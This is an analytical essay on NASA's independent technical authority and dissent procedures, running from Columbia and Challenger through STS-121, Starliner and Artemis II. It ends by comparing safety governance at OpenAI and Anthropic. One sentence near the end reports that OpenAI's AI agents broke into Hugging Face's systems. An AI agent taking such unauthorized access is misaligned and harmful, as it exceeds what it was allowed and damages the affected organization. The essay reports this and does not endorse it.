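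In its chapter comparing the two accidents, the Columbia board traced both to the same sequence of events. Presidents and Congresses accepted NASA's ambitious plans but gave it tight budgets. NASA tried to run the shuttle like a business, with deadlines and efficiency targets, although it was still an experimental vehicle. Both times, NASA cut its safety staff when money was short, and before Columbia it assumed contractors would take over more of the safety work. Engineers then had too little test data to support their worries, and managers asked them to prove the shuttle was unsafe. Different people were in charge during the two accidents, 17 years apart, and the board argued that NASA could not solve such problems with resignations and transfers, although individuals were still accountable for what they did.

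The similarities are real, but the Board found them in hindsight, after two disasters. NASA completed 87 flights between the accidents under many of the same conditions. Those successes do not prove that the risk was small, as Feynman had argued about the flights before Challenger, but because of them, how much of the risk came from how NASA was organized cannot be determined from the accident record alone.

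The Board chose to change who controlled the shuttle's technical requirements. It also considered two other remedies. It thought improving NASA's procedures would not be enough, and it rejected grounding the shuttle because it wanted human spaceflight to continue. The Board had no confidence that "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. When the report came out, the Board's chairman, Harold Gehman, said the organizational cause of the accident was "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances," according to Warwick.

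### What the technical authority would do

Recommendation R7.5-1 called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority, responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and for every waiver of them. The full text in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* gives the authority at least eight functions. Some of them would probably have made a large difference to the earlier O-ring and foam decisions, and others very little:

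| Function | O-rings | Foam |
|---|---|---|
| Develop and maintain technical standards for all shuttle projects | It could have set a minimum temperature for the booster joint before the night of the launch | It could have enforced the original rule against shedding debris |
| Be the only body that can waive those standards | The booster project and program managers could not have accepted the joint's lack of a backup by themselves | Flying with a tank that broke the debris rule would have required its permission |
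| Analyze trends and risk for parts, for the whole shuttle and across NASA | It could have compared joint damage with temperature on every flight | It could have found the two missed bipod losses and corrected the 99 percent estimate before STS-113 |
| Own the analyses of how parts fail and the hazard reports | It could have corrected the 1R rating on the problem reports | It could have rewritten the old hazard report on debris |
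| Analyze hazards that involve several parts of the shuttle | It could have studied the putty, leak check, cold and joint movement together | It could have asked what foam from Marshall's tank would do to Johnson's orbiter, and ordered tests on the wing panels |
| Decide what is and is not an anomaly | It could have classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so that Level II had to review it | Program managers could not have reduced the STS-112 loss to an "action" |
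| Independently verify that the shuttle is ready to launch | Someone outside Marshall and Thiokol would have had to judge the case for flying | Someone outside the tank project would have had to check its case for STS-113 |
| Approve the terms for recertifying the shuttle | Almost no effect, since this concerned flights after 2010 | Almost no effect, for the same reason |

The last function concerned the Board's plan to recheck the aging shuttle, from its materials up to whole systems, before NASA flew it beyond 2010. (The recommendation gives the wrong number for this plan: R9.1-1 instead of R9.2-1.)

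NASA headquarters would fund the safety authority directly, and the authority would have no connection to the program's schedule or costs. The shuttle program had held the authority's powers itself, including the power to grant waivers, while also being responsible for cost and schedule. In 2003 it had 4,222 items in the two most critical categories and had waived requirements for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. Managers who could get a waiver from their own program had little reason to spend time and money eliminating the need for one.

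The power to decide what counted as an anomaly might have mattered most, because much of the later review depended on that decision. Mulloy's project had declined to use the label for the O-rings, as had Dittemore's board for the foam loss on STS-112, and both had flights to launch. An authority with no schedule to keep would have had less reason to avoid the label.

An independent safety authority could still have made the same mistakes. Its engineers would have come from the same profession, and often from the same centers, as the people they checked. In 1985 headquarters heard the whole history of the O-rings and let the flights continue. In 2002 the 99 percent estimate for the foam came from the headquarters safety office, which did not work for the shuttle program. Independence would have removed one reason to accept weak arguments, but the authority would also have needed people who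 could recognize that the arguments were weak.

None of the eight functions specifically covered requests for pictures of a shuttle in orbit. The authority could have declared the strike on Columbia's wing an anomaly, which might have forced managers to investigate it properly. In other recommendations, the Board asked NASA to arrange for images of every shuttle in orbit as a standard requirement, so that engineers would no longer have to show a need for them, and to train the Mission Management Team for emergencies after launch.

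### A separate recommendation for safety staff

Recommendation R7.5-2 dealt with the safety organization. Its staff would check whether the program had followed its procedures and dealt with known hazards, while the technical authority's engineers would write the requirements and decide whether NASA could fly without meeting one. The Board wanted the headquarters Office of Safety and Mission Assurance, the successor to the office created in 1986, to have its own funding and direct authority over all the shuttle's safety staff. At the time, the office was responsible for policy, advice, coordination and budgets, but not for carrying out the safety work.

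This was largely what the Rogers Commission had asked for 17 years earlier. The technical authority went further. A safety office can object to a waiver, but if the program grants its own waivers, its managers can fly despite the objection. Under R7.5-1, the program would have had to persuade the authority before it could fly, which would have put the burden of proof back on the people who wanted to launch, at least when the shuttle did not meet a requirement.

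A third recommendation, R7.5-3, was for NASA to reorganize the office that coordinated the different parts of the shuttle, because that office did not cover the orbiter. Responsibility for the foam problem had shifted between the tank and orbiter offices for years, and at times no office had held it.

### Submarines, reactors and Air Force rockets

The Board based its design on three organizations that it thought managed dangerous technology well. One was Naval Reactors, which is run jointly by the Navy and the Department of Energy and is responsible for the nuclear reactors on American warships. By 2003 it had more than 5,500 reactor-years of experience without a reactor accident. Its director serves for at least eight years, and it records the reason for every technical requirement. If nobody disagrees with a proposal, Naval Reactors managers must look for weaknesses in it themselves. The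 organization had also trained more than 5,000 people on the lessons of Challenger, while NASA had no comparable training for its new engineers.

The Navy set up SUBSAFE, a program to prevent flooding in submarines, two months after it lost the submarine Thresher in 1963. Until a submarine passed the new certification, the Navy limited how deep it could go. Program managers cannot relax a SUBSAFE requirement without approval from both the organization responsible for the technical requirements and another that checks compliance.

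The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's third example was the Aerospace Corporation, a research organization that checks rockets for the Air Force. Its engineers follow each rocket from the design stage, run their own analyses and tests, and send the Air Force a formal letter verifying that the rocket is ready for launch. The Board reported that rockets in this program failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial rockets, and credited Aerospace's work with significantly reducing engineering errors.

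Those two percentages are weak evidence for an independent authority. They came from a briefing at a September 2002 forum held by the Aerospace Corporation, whose own work was under discussion. The Board did not give the number of launches or the years they covered. A rate of 2.9 percent could mean one failure in 34 launches or three in 103, and the larger sample would deserve more confidence. The Air Force may also have used older and better-tested rockets, or spent more on each launch. The comparison also does not show that NASA was doing worse, since it had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or 1.8 percent. But a lost shuttle killed its crew, so NASA could not accept a rate that might be tolerable for satellites.

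The Navy's record is more impressive but hard to apply to the shuttle. The Navy operated many reactors for long periods, while the shuttle fleet had spent a total of about three years in orbit. The Board acknowledged that the organizations differed in size, complexity and purpose. The Navy programs also had long-serving leaders, thorough training and, in the case of SUBSAFE, relative protection from budget pressure, so nobody can tell how much of their success was due to independent technical authority. The Board also chose only successful organizations. To test its idea properly, it would have needed examples of organizations that had such an authority and still failed.

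The Navy had sent submarines to sea for decades without letting program managers waive their own safety requirements, so NASA could not reasonably claim that such a rule would make a demanding program unworkable.

### Objections and the Board's answers

NASA had argued in 1990 that project managers were accountable for every part of their projects, including safety, and should therefore control safety funding. Giving safety to someone else would divide that responsibility. The Board thought it was already divided. A readiness review required signatures from everyone responsible, which in the Board's view left nobody accountable, and the roles of the shuttle's safety offices overlapped so much that it was hard to tell who was in charge. The Board proposed making program managers responsible for cost and schedule and the technical authority responsible for the requirements.

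NASA also worried that managers would stop thinking hard about safety if they could leave the decisions to a separate office. GAO had replied in 1990 that managers should remain responsible for safety in their own projects, but someone else should judge how well they were doing it. The Board answered with the example of the Navy, where the fleet operates its reactors day to day but an independent part of Naval Reactors sets the limits. The example shows that people can take responsibility for a dangerous machine without controlling its safety limits, although shuttle managers might not have done so.

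NASA's fear was reasonable, but managers had already deferred to others when there was no independent authority. Before Challenger, officials at Levels I and II trusted the certificates from lower levels. Mulloy felt fully responsible for the boosters, but that did not make him more cautious about the cold. He was also responsible for keeping them on schedule, so feeling responsible could just as easily have led him to resist a delay.

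A practical objection to outside authority was that people outside a project know less about it. NASA told the General Accounting Office (GAO) in 1990 that central funding for safety would reduce contact between safety staff and the programs, and would require many more administrators. GAO doubted that a large new staff was needed, since the centers' safety budgets were only about 1 percent of NASA's research and development budget. The Columbia board took the objection about knowledge seriously and wanted the technical authority to analyze risks itself and own the hazard reports. It admired the Aerospace Corporation for having its own laboratories as well as independent judgment. This work would cost much more than signing a certificate, but without it the authority would have to depend on the program's account of the risks.

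The Board itself raised the objection that a new authority would make NASA more complicated. It had studied Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable in complex systems, and accepted his point that extra layers of protection can create new ways to fail. It also warned that the risk of error rises at first after a reorganization, because old and new ways of working compete and knowledge gets lost. The Board still insisted that "changes must be made." It argued that NASA had repeatedly compromised the shuttle's requirements because nobody outside the program had the power to protect them.

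That reply does not show that the new arrangement would be safer overall, but much of the proposal reassigned existing decisions instead of adding another layer of review. NASA already granted waivers and classified anomalies, and R7.5-1 would give both tasks to a different group. The greater danger was that NASA would create the authority but leave the old boards and reviews in place.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board predicted that people inside NASA would resist these changes. It also knew that organizations tend to return to their old priorities as time passes after a disaster. After Challenger, NASA had made many of the recommended changes and later undone them. Before the shuttle could fly again, NASA had to prepare a detailed plan for the technical authority, but did not have to set it up. It then had to report to Congress every year on its progress.

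## Technical authority at NASA since 2004

NASA set up its first technical authority in late 2004, more than six months before the next shuttle launch, by making the chief engineer the Independent Technical Authority for the whole agency. He issued written warrants to individual engineers, each for one system, such as the orbiter, or one discipline, such as materials. Warrant holders set the technical requirements and ruled on waivers within their area. They answered to the chief engineer, and the shuttle program did not pay for their work.

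This was close to the Columbia Board's recommendation R7.5-1. Michael Griffin became NASA's administrator in April 2005, and in 2006 he moved the authority to the engineering organizations at the field centers. Most of the engineers who knew the hardware worked there, so they were well placed to judge a program's arguments, but they also worked every day with the managers they were supposed to check.

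### A second chain of command

Since March 2007, NASA's rulebook for spaceflight programs, NPR 7120.5, has separated two chains of command, both of which lead up to the administrator. Program and project managers, who are responsible for cost and schedule, report through the mission directorates at headquarters. The technical chain runs from the chief engineer, the chief of safety and mission assurance, and the chief health and medical officer through the centers to the engineers and safety officers assigned to each program.

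People with technical authority sit on a program's boards, but their funding must come from outside that program. Before a program exposes a crew to a risk, the technical authorities must concur, the astronauts or their representative must consent, and the manager must formally accept the risk.

If a technical authority refuses, both sides take the dispute to the next level of their own chain, and the administrator settles it if nobody below can. NASA prefers to resolve disputes before anyone acts, but a manager may go ahead in the meantime after telling the next level of both chains.

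### How a formal dissent works

Any team member can file a dissent, whether or not they hold technical authority. Under NASA's rules, people can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and formally dissent, which means asking higher management to review the issue.

The two sides then write a joint paper with the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. They send it to the next level of management in every chain involved and notify the level above that. If there is no time for a paper, they present the same material together in person and write it up later. The manager who rules on the dissent must record the decision and send it to the dissenter. A dissenter who still disagrees can appeal, if necessary all the way to the administrator.

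Under these rules, a formal dispute between Thiokol's engineers and Mulloy would have gone to Aldrich, and Moore would have known about it. Someone would also have had to record why NASA did not want pictures of Columbia's wing. But the procedure starts only when somebody files a dissent. Boisjoly stopped arguing once his managers had heard him, and Rocha never sent his angriest e-mail. Both might well have chosen to disagree but support the decision, as the rules allow.

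### What NASA left out of R7.5-1

The present arrangement differs from the Board's proposal in several ways:

| | R7.5-1 | NASA since 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | One authority for the shuttle's technical requirements | Three authorities, spread across headquarters and the centers |
| Funding | Directly from headquarters | From outside the program, partly through the centers |
| Waivers | Only the authority can grant them | Whoever owns a requirement decides, and programs own many of theirs |
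| Anomalies | The authority decides what counts as one | Programs classify most problems, with technical authorities on their boards |
| Launch readiness | The authority verifies it independently | Technical authorities sign or refuse to sign, and the administrator can overrule them |

NASA did not give its technical authorities sole control of waivers and anomalies, the two powers most likely to have changed the O-ring and foam decisions. The center directors are another weak point because they belong to the technical chain, but their centers rely on programs for much of their work.

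NASA came closer to providing the independent analysis the Board wanted. In 2003 it created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, whose engineers run their own tests on other people's projects. Its first director was Ralph Roe, one of the managers who had told Linda Ham that they knew of no requirement for images of Columbia.

### Early verdicts on the reforms

NASA appointed a Return to Flight Task Group to check its work on the Board's recommendations. Seven members added a much harsher view to the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005). They agreed that the improvements to the shuttle were real, but thought NASA had concentrated on the 15 recommendations it had to meet before launch and neglected the behavior behind them. They wrote that NASA had encouraged everyone to speak up, and that "more people were talking, but not many more were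 listening." In their view, rank and strength of personality still often counted for more than analysis.

Their examples concern the powers that R7.5-1 was meant to take from the program. Critics had often blamed the shuttle program for having too many waivers, so in February 2005 the tank project listed the gaps in its certification in a "Verification Limitations Document" to avoid needing waivers for them. An authority that controls waivers can't do much if a project avoids asking for them. At another review that month, a senior manager said that items did not have to be certified to fly, and nobody at the table objected.

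Roe formally asked NASA to pause development of more than 20 computer models for predicting debris damage so that his staff at the new Engineering and Safety Center could evaluate them. According to Crippen and colleagues, the shuttle program ignored the request, although the center later carried out limited reviews.

They also blamed the schedule. Their list of launch dates shows that NASA changed the date 14 times between the loss of Columbia and the launch in July 2005. Engineers kept choosing solutions they could finish in a few months, and several said they would have chosen differently if they had known the shuttle would be grounded for more than two years.

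The seven members were a minority. They acknowledged the advantage of hindsight and offered their examples as illustrations rather than full case studies. One of them, William Wegner, had been deputy director of Naval Reactors, so he was used to a stricter organization. However, before the July 2005 flight, they complained that officials were calling the new tank the "safest ever" without having measured how much safer it was. The tank again shed a large piece of foam on that flight.

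In her chapter in *NASA Cultures*, Diane Vaughan argued that a remedy has to match the cause, and that NASA's changes after Challenger failed because they left the causes in place. Organizations usually respond to an accident by fixing the broken part and correcting the people who made mistakes. Vaughan thought NASA also had to change the expectations and limits that outsiders imposed on it, and she warned that budgets were still tight and schedule pressure continued.

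Vaughan had helped write the Columbia Board's report, so she was partly defending her own diagnosis. Still, technical authority only changes who makes decisions within NASA. The White House had by then told the agency to finish the space station and retire the shuttle by 2010, and no chief engineer could extend that deadline. The deadline soon became part of an argument over the shuttle's foam insulation.

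### Two "no-go" votes on STS-121

For the second flight after Columbia, STS-121, NASA removed the section of foam that had come off in 2005. It kept the ice-frost ramps, 37 small pieces of foam over the brackets that held cables and pressure lines to the tank. Each weighed about a pound and a half, according to Kestenbaum (2006).

Engineers believed that a ramp would shed at most 0.2 pound at a time but could not prove it. They tested a new design in a wind tunnel, but a large chunk blew off. The old design lost only a little foam in the same conditions. Spaceflight Now reported that Griffin and other senior managers decided to keep the old ramps. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's chief of safety, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, already opposed this when the tank was about to leave for Florida.

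The Flight Readiness Review ended on June 17, 2006, with a vote by about 20 senior officials. O'Connor and Scolese voted "no-go" because the ramps were rated "probable/catastrophic," meaning that foam from them was likely to destroy a shuttle at some point in the program's life. They wanted NASA to redesign the ramps first. A group of propulsion engineers from Johnson, Kennedy and Marshall also called the risk unacceptable, according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006). A review panel at Marshall had also recommended against flying with the old ramps. The majority voted to launch, and Griffin agreed.

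*Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reported that this would be the first shuttle flight with a system NASA had formally put in its "unacceptable risk" category. R7.5-1 would have required an independent authority to verify that the shuttle was ready, and it is hard to see how it could have done so with that rating in place. Under the arrangement NASA chose instead, the rating and the two votes were advice to the administrator.

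### Why O'Connor and Scolese did not fight on

O'Connor and Scolese declined to concur when they signed the certificate of flight readiness, but they added handwritten notes saying that they did not oppose Griffin's decision (Harwood, 2006, *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*). If foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could move into the space station and wait for a rescue. The two men repeated this two days after the review in *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* (O'Connor and Scolese, 2006). They still thought NASA should redesign the ramps first, but did not see them as a threat to the crew's safe return.

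An appeal would have achieved little anyway, because the last step in the procedure was Griffin, who had already heard them at the review and decided. They could have gone to the White House, to Congress or to the press, or resigned, but those are drastic steps for people who believed the astronauts would survive.

That belief depended on the crew finding the damage, the station supporting them for weeks, and NASA launching a second shuttle with the same kind of ramps on its tank. The Return to Flight Task Group thought the plan was workable but called it a last resort. It said that using the plan would certainly end the shuttle program and might end the station too.

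Griffin did not accept the "probable/catastrophic" rating. He argued that foam would not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit, where the crew could inspect the damage and either repair it or shelter on the station. *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained* quotes him as saying that he did not see this as "a crew loss situation." His other reason for flying was the retirement deadline. He told reporters that NASA would have to take "some programmatic risks" to finish the station in time, according to Spaceflight Now. He also accepted that losing another orbiter would probably end the program.

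Weighing the risk to an orbiter against the need to finish the space station is a proper job for an administrator, and neither the chief engineer nor the safety chief was responsible for the station. Griffin's disagreement with the risk rating is more troubling, because the ratings exist so that people who do not need the launch can judge how dangerous something is, and Griffin, as head of the agency, needed this launch.

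### What a safe flight could show

Discovery launched on July 4 and landed safely on July 17. NASA could resume building the station that autumn.

The ramps did not cause a disaster on that flight, and almost everyone had expected that they would not. If the engineers who feared the ramps most were right that there was an even chance of losing an orbiter to them over 20 flights, the chance on any single flight was about 3.4 percent. A safe landing was therefore very likely whether or not those engineers were right. The flight also did not test the rescue plan, which was the main reason O'Connor and Scolese had accepted the launch.

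The decision is easier to judge by how Griffin made it than by its outcome. Unlike Aldrich and Moore in 1986, he knew exactly who objected and why. The objectors put their position in writing, and he gave his reasons in public. The decision would have been just as well informed if the ramps had destroyed Discovery.

### STS-119, a launch that waited

Discovery was due to launch on mission STS-119 on February 12, 2009. On the previous shuttle flight, a small piece had broken off a valve that sent hydrogen gas from a main engine back to the fuel tank. Engineers worried that a loose piece might puncture the pipe behind the valve.

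NASA postponed the launch to run more tests. On February 20 it held a second readiness review, which lasted more than 12 hours. Engineering and safety officials did not accept that the program understood the risk, and William Gerstenmaier, the head of space operations, did not approve the launch. Further tests and a better way to find cracks in the valves persuaded officials at the next review, on March 6, to approve it. A separate hydrogen leak then delayed the launch by a few days, and Discovery flew on March 15.

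The program had to show that the valves were safe, and when it could not, NASA waited about a month, although the shuttle might have flown safely in February. Unlike O'Connor and Scolese three years earlier, the dissenters feared a problem that could kill the crew during ascent, when no rescue was possible.

### Starliner's thrusters

NASA retired the shuttle in 2011 and began to buy rides to the International Space Station from private companies through its Commercial Crew Program. SpaceX started flying astronauts in 2020. Boeing's Starliner capsule first flew with a crew on June 5, 2024. The two astronauts aboard, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, expected to be away for 8 to 14 days, according to NASA.

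As Starliner approached the station, five of its thrusters failed and it temporarily lost the ability to fully control its movement. The crew and Mission Control recovered four of the thrusters and docked. Investigators later praised the decision to dock, because backing away could have made the thruster problems worse.

NASA then had to decide how to bring the astronauts home. Boeing said on August 2 that it was confident in the capsule. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, later said that Boeing and the Commercial Crew Program had signaled all summer that they expected the crew to return in Starliner. Other parts of NASA did not agree, he said in *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*.

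Ground tests showed that a Teflon part in Starliner's thrusters swelled when heated and blocked the flow of propellant. Engineers could not predict how much use would cause this during the trip home, when the spacecraft needed the thrusters to hold its position as larger engines slowed it down. On August 24 NASA decided to land Starliner empty and bring the astronauts back in a SpaceX capsule. Officials said the decision was unanimous, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024).

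There seems to have been no formal dissent. Ten days before the decision, Russ DeLoach, the chief of safety and mission assurance, told reporters that he was concentrating on "combating organizational silence," even if this slowed things down. NASA officials said at the same briefing that nobody could dissent yet because no decision had been made. Most people thought they needed more data. The formal procedure therefore played little part in the weeks of argument over what to test and what counted as enough, which largely determined the outcome.

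The empty capsule landed in New Mexico on September 7. Two thrusters ran hotter than expected, and a different kind of thruster, on the crew cabin, failed. Officials said Wilmore and Williams would have landed safely. Investigators later found that the cabin thruster's failure had left only one backup, and that a crew would have died if that backup had also failed. The safe landing does not prove that NASA was too cautious, just as the safe flight of STS-121 does not prove that Griffin was right.

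### What the Starliner investigators found

In February 2025 NASA chartered an independent team to investigate the flight. The team completed its report that November, and NASA published it on February 19, 2026. That day it also classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, because of the capsule's loss of control near the station and the financial damage. Jared Isaacman, who had become administrator two months earlier, said the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership rather than hardware.

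The investigators interviewed 66 people about how the organizations had worked together. They found that leaders of Boeing and the Commercial Crew Program had repeatedly seemed ready to bring the crew home in Starliner before engineers had resolved the thruster problem. Technical authorities, the station program and the flight operations directorate felt that these leaders undervalued or ignored them, and one witness remembered people asking, "Why bother?" According to a passage quoted in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026), it took "governance intervention" to get more data analyzed before the final decision.

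Some witnesses also thought that NASA had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Precourt had similarly told reporters that NASA should have treated Starliner as unfit to carry the crew home until the agency knew how to prevent more failures. Many people had instead tried to prove it safe, according to Gizmodo's *Safety panel calls NASA out for downplaying the Boeing Starliner mess*.

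Accounts of the meetings differ widely. Steve Stich, the head of the Commercial Crew Program, said in September 2024 that there had been "some tension in the room" but no yelling or screaming. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that witnesses told the investigators people had yelled, and that one called the meetings "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in." Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* adds that people berated safety engineers while their microphones were muted. Stich may have been describing the final meetings, after Boeing had changed some key people and the discussions had improved. But he was speaking for the program whose conduct was in question, and the witnesses' accounts are more convincing because several of them raised the subject without being asked.

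SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) lists the finding that the program's managers felt overwhelmed by outside input, while other NASA teams felt excluded. Roles overlapped so much that it was unclear who had the authority to decide.

NASA also failed to classify the problem early. Isaacman said officials had not declared a mishap in 2024 because they worried about the program's reputation. Precourt thought a prompt declaration would have made it much clearer who was responsible for the decision about the crew. Under R7.5-1, the technical authority would have classified the problem.

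### Why the crew launched at all

Technical authority worked better after Starliner docked than before it launched. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022. According to Isaacman, the investigations had often stopped before finding the cause or had accepted a failure as an unexplained anomaly. Tests before the 2019 flight had already shown that the thrusters might exceed their approved temperature limits. NASA accepted the risk and put two astronauts on board, much as it had kept flying the shuttle with O-ring and foam damage it did not understand.

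NASA's engineers also knew less about Starliner than earlier engineers had known about the shuttle. The investigators listed NASA's "hands-off approach" to the contract as a root cause, along with poor systems engineering at Boeing. Starliner's propulsion system lacked the backups NASA required for leaving orbit. Nobody noticed this design flaw from early development until shortly before the crewed launch, so even independent engineers could not have objected to it earlier.

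The third root cause was the Commercial Crew Program's aim of having two companies able to carry astronauts. Isaacman accepted that this aim had influenced engineering decisions, but argued that the country needed more than one way to reach orbit. The schedule also kept people in a constant rush, because the program spent 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight within six months of a planned launch date. Crippen and colleagues had described the same pattern in 2005.

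The investigation supports the case for technical authority in one respect, because the managers who wanted to bring the crew home in Starliner did not get their way, even though they ran the program and had Boeing's support. NASA also had another capsule available. Some witnesses thought that several leaders, who had worked on the shuttle, still assumed that a crew had to return in the spacecraft it launched in.

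### The Artemis II heat shield

In 2022 NASA sent its new Orion capsule around the Moon without a crew on the Artemis I mission. When Orion came back, chunks of its heat shield were missing. The shield is made of Avcoat, a material designed to char and wear away in a controlled way. NASA concluded that the Avcoat was not porous enough, so gas built up inside and cracked it. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, risen again and then descended, which gave the gas more time to collect.

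The heat shield for Artemis II, the first Orion flight with astronauts, had the same design. NASA decided to keep it and change the reentry path so that Orion would spend less time at the temperatures that had caused the damage.

Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had researched heat shields at NASA and flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, became the best-known critic of this plan. He argued that NASA's model could predict when the Avcoat would start to crack but not how the cracks would grow, according to TechSpot. He called the plan "playing Russian roulette" with the crew. Another critic, Dr. Pope, blamed how NASA had made the shield and said that "expediency won over safety," according to *Former NASA engineer warns about heat shield on Artemis II moon mission*.

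Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, served on the independent team that reviewed the damage for NASA. He told CNN that this was "a deviant heat shield" and not one NASA would want to give its astronauts. But he supported the flight because he thought NASA now understood the problem. All four crew members also said they were confident in the shield.

Isaacman invited Camarda and other outside experts to a review at headquarters on January 8, 2026. The meeting lasted more than three hours. NASA's engineers presented tests of what would happen if large pieces of the shield came off completely. They had heated the structure underneath for up to ten minutes and concluded that it would hold and keep the crew safe, according to a report quoted in Jatan, in *Moon Monday #257*. Isaacman then said he had "full confidence" in the shield, as Berger (2026) reported in *Is Orion's heat shield really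 safe?*

However, Isaacman had told the meeting at the start that he accepted the decision to fly, according to an account reprinted by The Silicon Graybeard (2026). Camarda's own account, *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, says he asked NASA to present a figure from the independent team's report that showed pieces had broken off the material during a ground test. He wrote that NASA had not planned to show it, that people at the meeting dismissed the early sign of trouble as easy to overlook, and that Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator, replied, "Hindsight is 20/20."

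Camarda's account is hardly neutral, since he lost the dispute. Unlike any engineer at Thiokol, he got a hearing from the administrator. But the hearing came after the decision, so he had to try to overturn it instead of helping to make it. He had also left NASA, and the formal dissent procedure gives outsiders no right to a written answer or an appeal.

Artemis II launched on April 1, 2026, and splashed down safely on April 10, according to NASA (2026). In October, NASA published a fuller analysis. Engineers had found nine spots where the heat shield had lost charred material, compared with 103 on Artemis I.

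This is better evidence about NASA's reasoning than the safe flight of STS-121 was, because NASA had predicted that a different path would reduce the damage, and the damage fell by about a factor of ten. The critics had not predicted a disaster, and Camarda himself did not think one was likely on this flight. He worried that NASA could not calculate how close the shield was to failing, and nine spots of damage on one flight do not show whether it can.

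## What safety staff at AI laboratories can decide

The people who check the most capable AI models for dangers usually work for the company that wants to train or release them. They test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it goes beyond its instructions. Their employer then decides whether to keep training the model, let staff use it, or sell it. A delay costs money and may let a competitor get ahead, so a safety team with bad news can be in much the same position as Thiokol's engineers.

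Safety frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities an AI company tests for and who decides what to do about them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them. The companies write the frameworks themselves and can change them. Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, give their safety staff quite different roles.

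### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model would make existing ways of causing severe harm much easier, and a Critical model would create new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

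Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests on the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several departments. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study, for example by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on how the harm could happen, what protects against it and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones.

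The safety group's recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership, which can reject it. A committee of the board of directors oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The safety group therefore strongly influences how dangerous OpenAI considers a model to be, but does not make the final decision on whether to release it.

OpenAI did not name the group's members when it published the framework in April 2025, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Outsiders therefore could not tell how many members were also responsible for delivering products. The board committee is easier to assess. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, no longer sits on it.

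Under the framework, the group should make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. This is sensible for any safety office that wants managers to listen, but it means the group has to consider the company's plans. The Columbia Board wanted its technical authority to ignore such plans.

OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to explain how it complies with laws in California and the European Union. This document sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not release the model without further safeguards. The document refers readers to the 2025 framework for details of who decides. OpenAI (2026) still called that earlier framework the foundation of its approach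 to the most serious risks.

The newer document also records that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold, without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had. Marshall's managers did the opposite when they took the lack of proof that the cold O-rings would fail as a reason to launch.

### Reaching the Critical level

In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It also promised to halt development of any model that did reach that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, a month after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Much of the existing document dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

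On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model called Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *Path to Astra* described the safeguards for Critical models but still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI could reasonably claim that it had now specified those safeguards, but it had not first updated the framework, although it had expected to.

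However, OpenAI did pause one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Many other projects related to Astra or cybersecurity also had to wait until they met a tougher security standard.

Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that people could not proceed with this work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. Her title suggests that she was responsible for both research and safety. That may have made it easier to stop the work, since she would not have had to persuade a separate research chief. But the arrangement depends on the person in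 charge choosing safety each time.

In November OpenAI described a stricter process for new models, which now need one safety review before they move from research to use by employees and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 framework, the test results for every covered model went to the group before release. The new wording is looser, but it comes from a blog post and may not signal a change. It is unclear which of the new reviews the group must see.

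### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Anthropic gives one safety official more formal power than anyone on OpenAI's advisory group. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those already reported on. Staff experts write it, and colleagues check it for weak reasoning and missing evidence.

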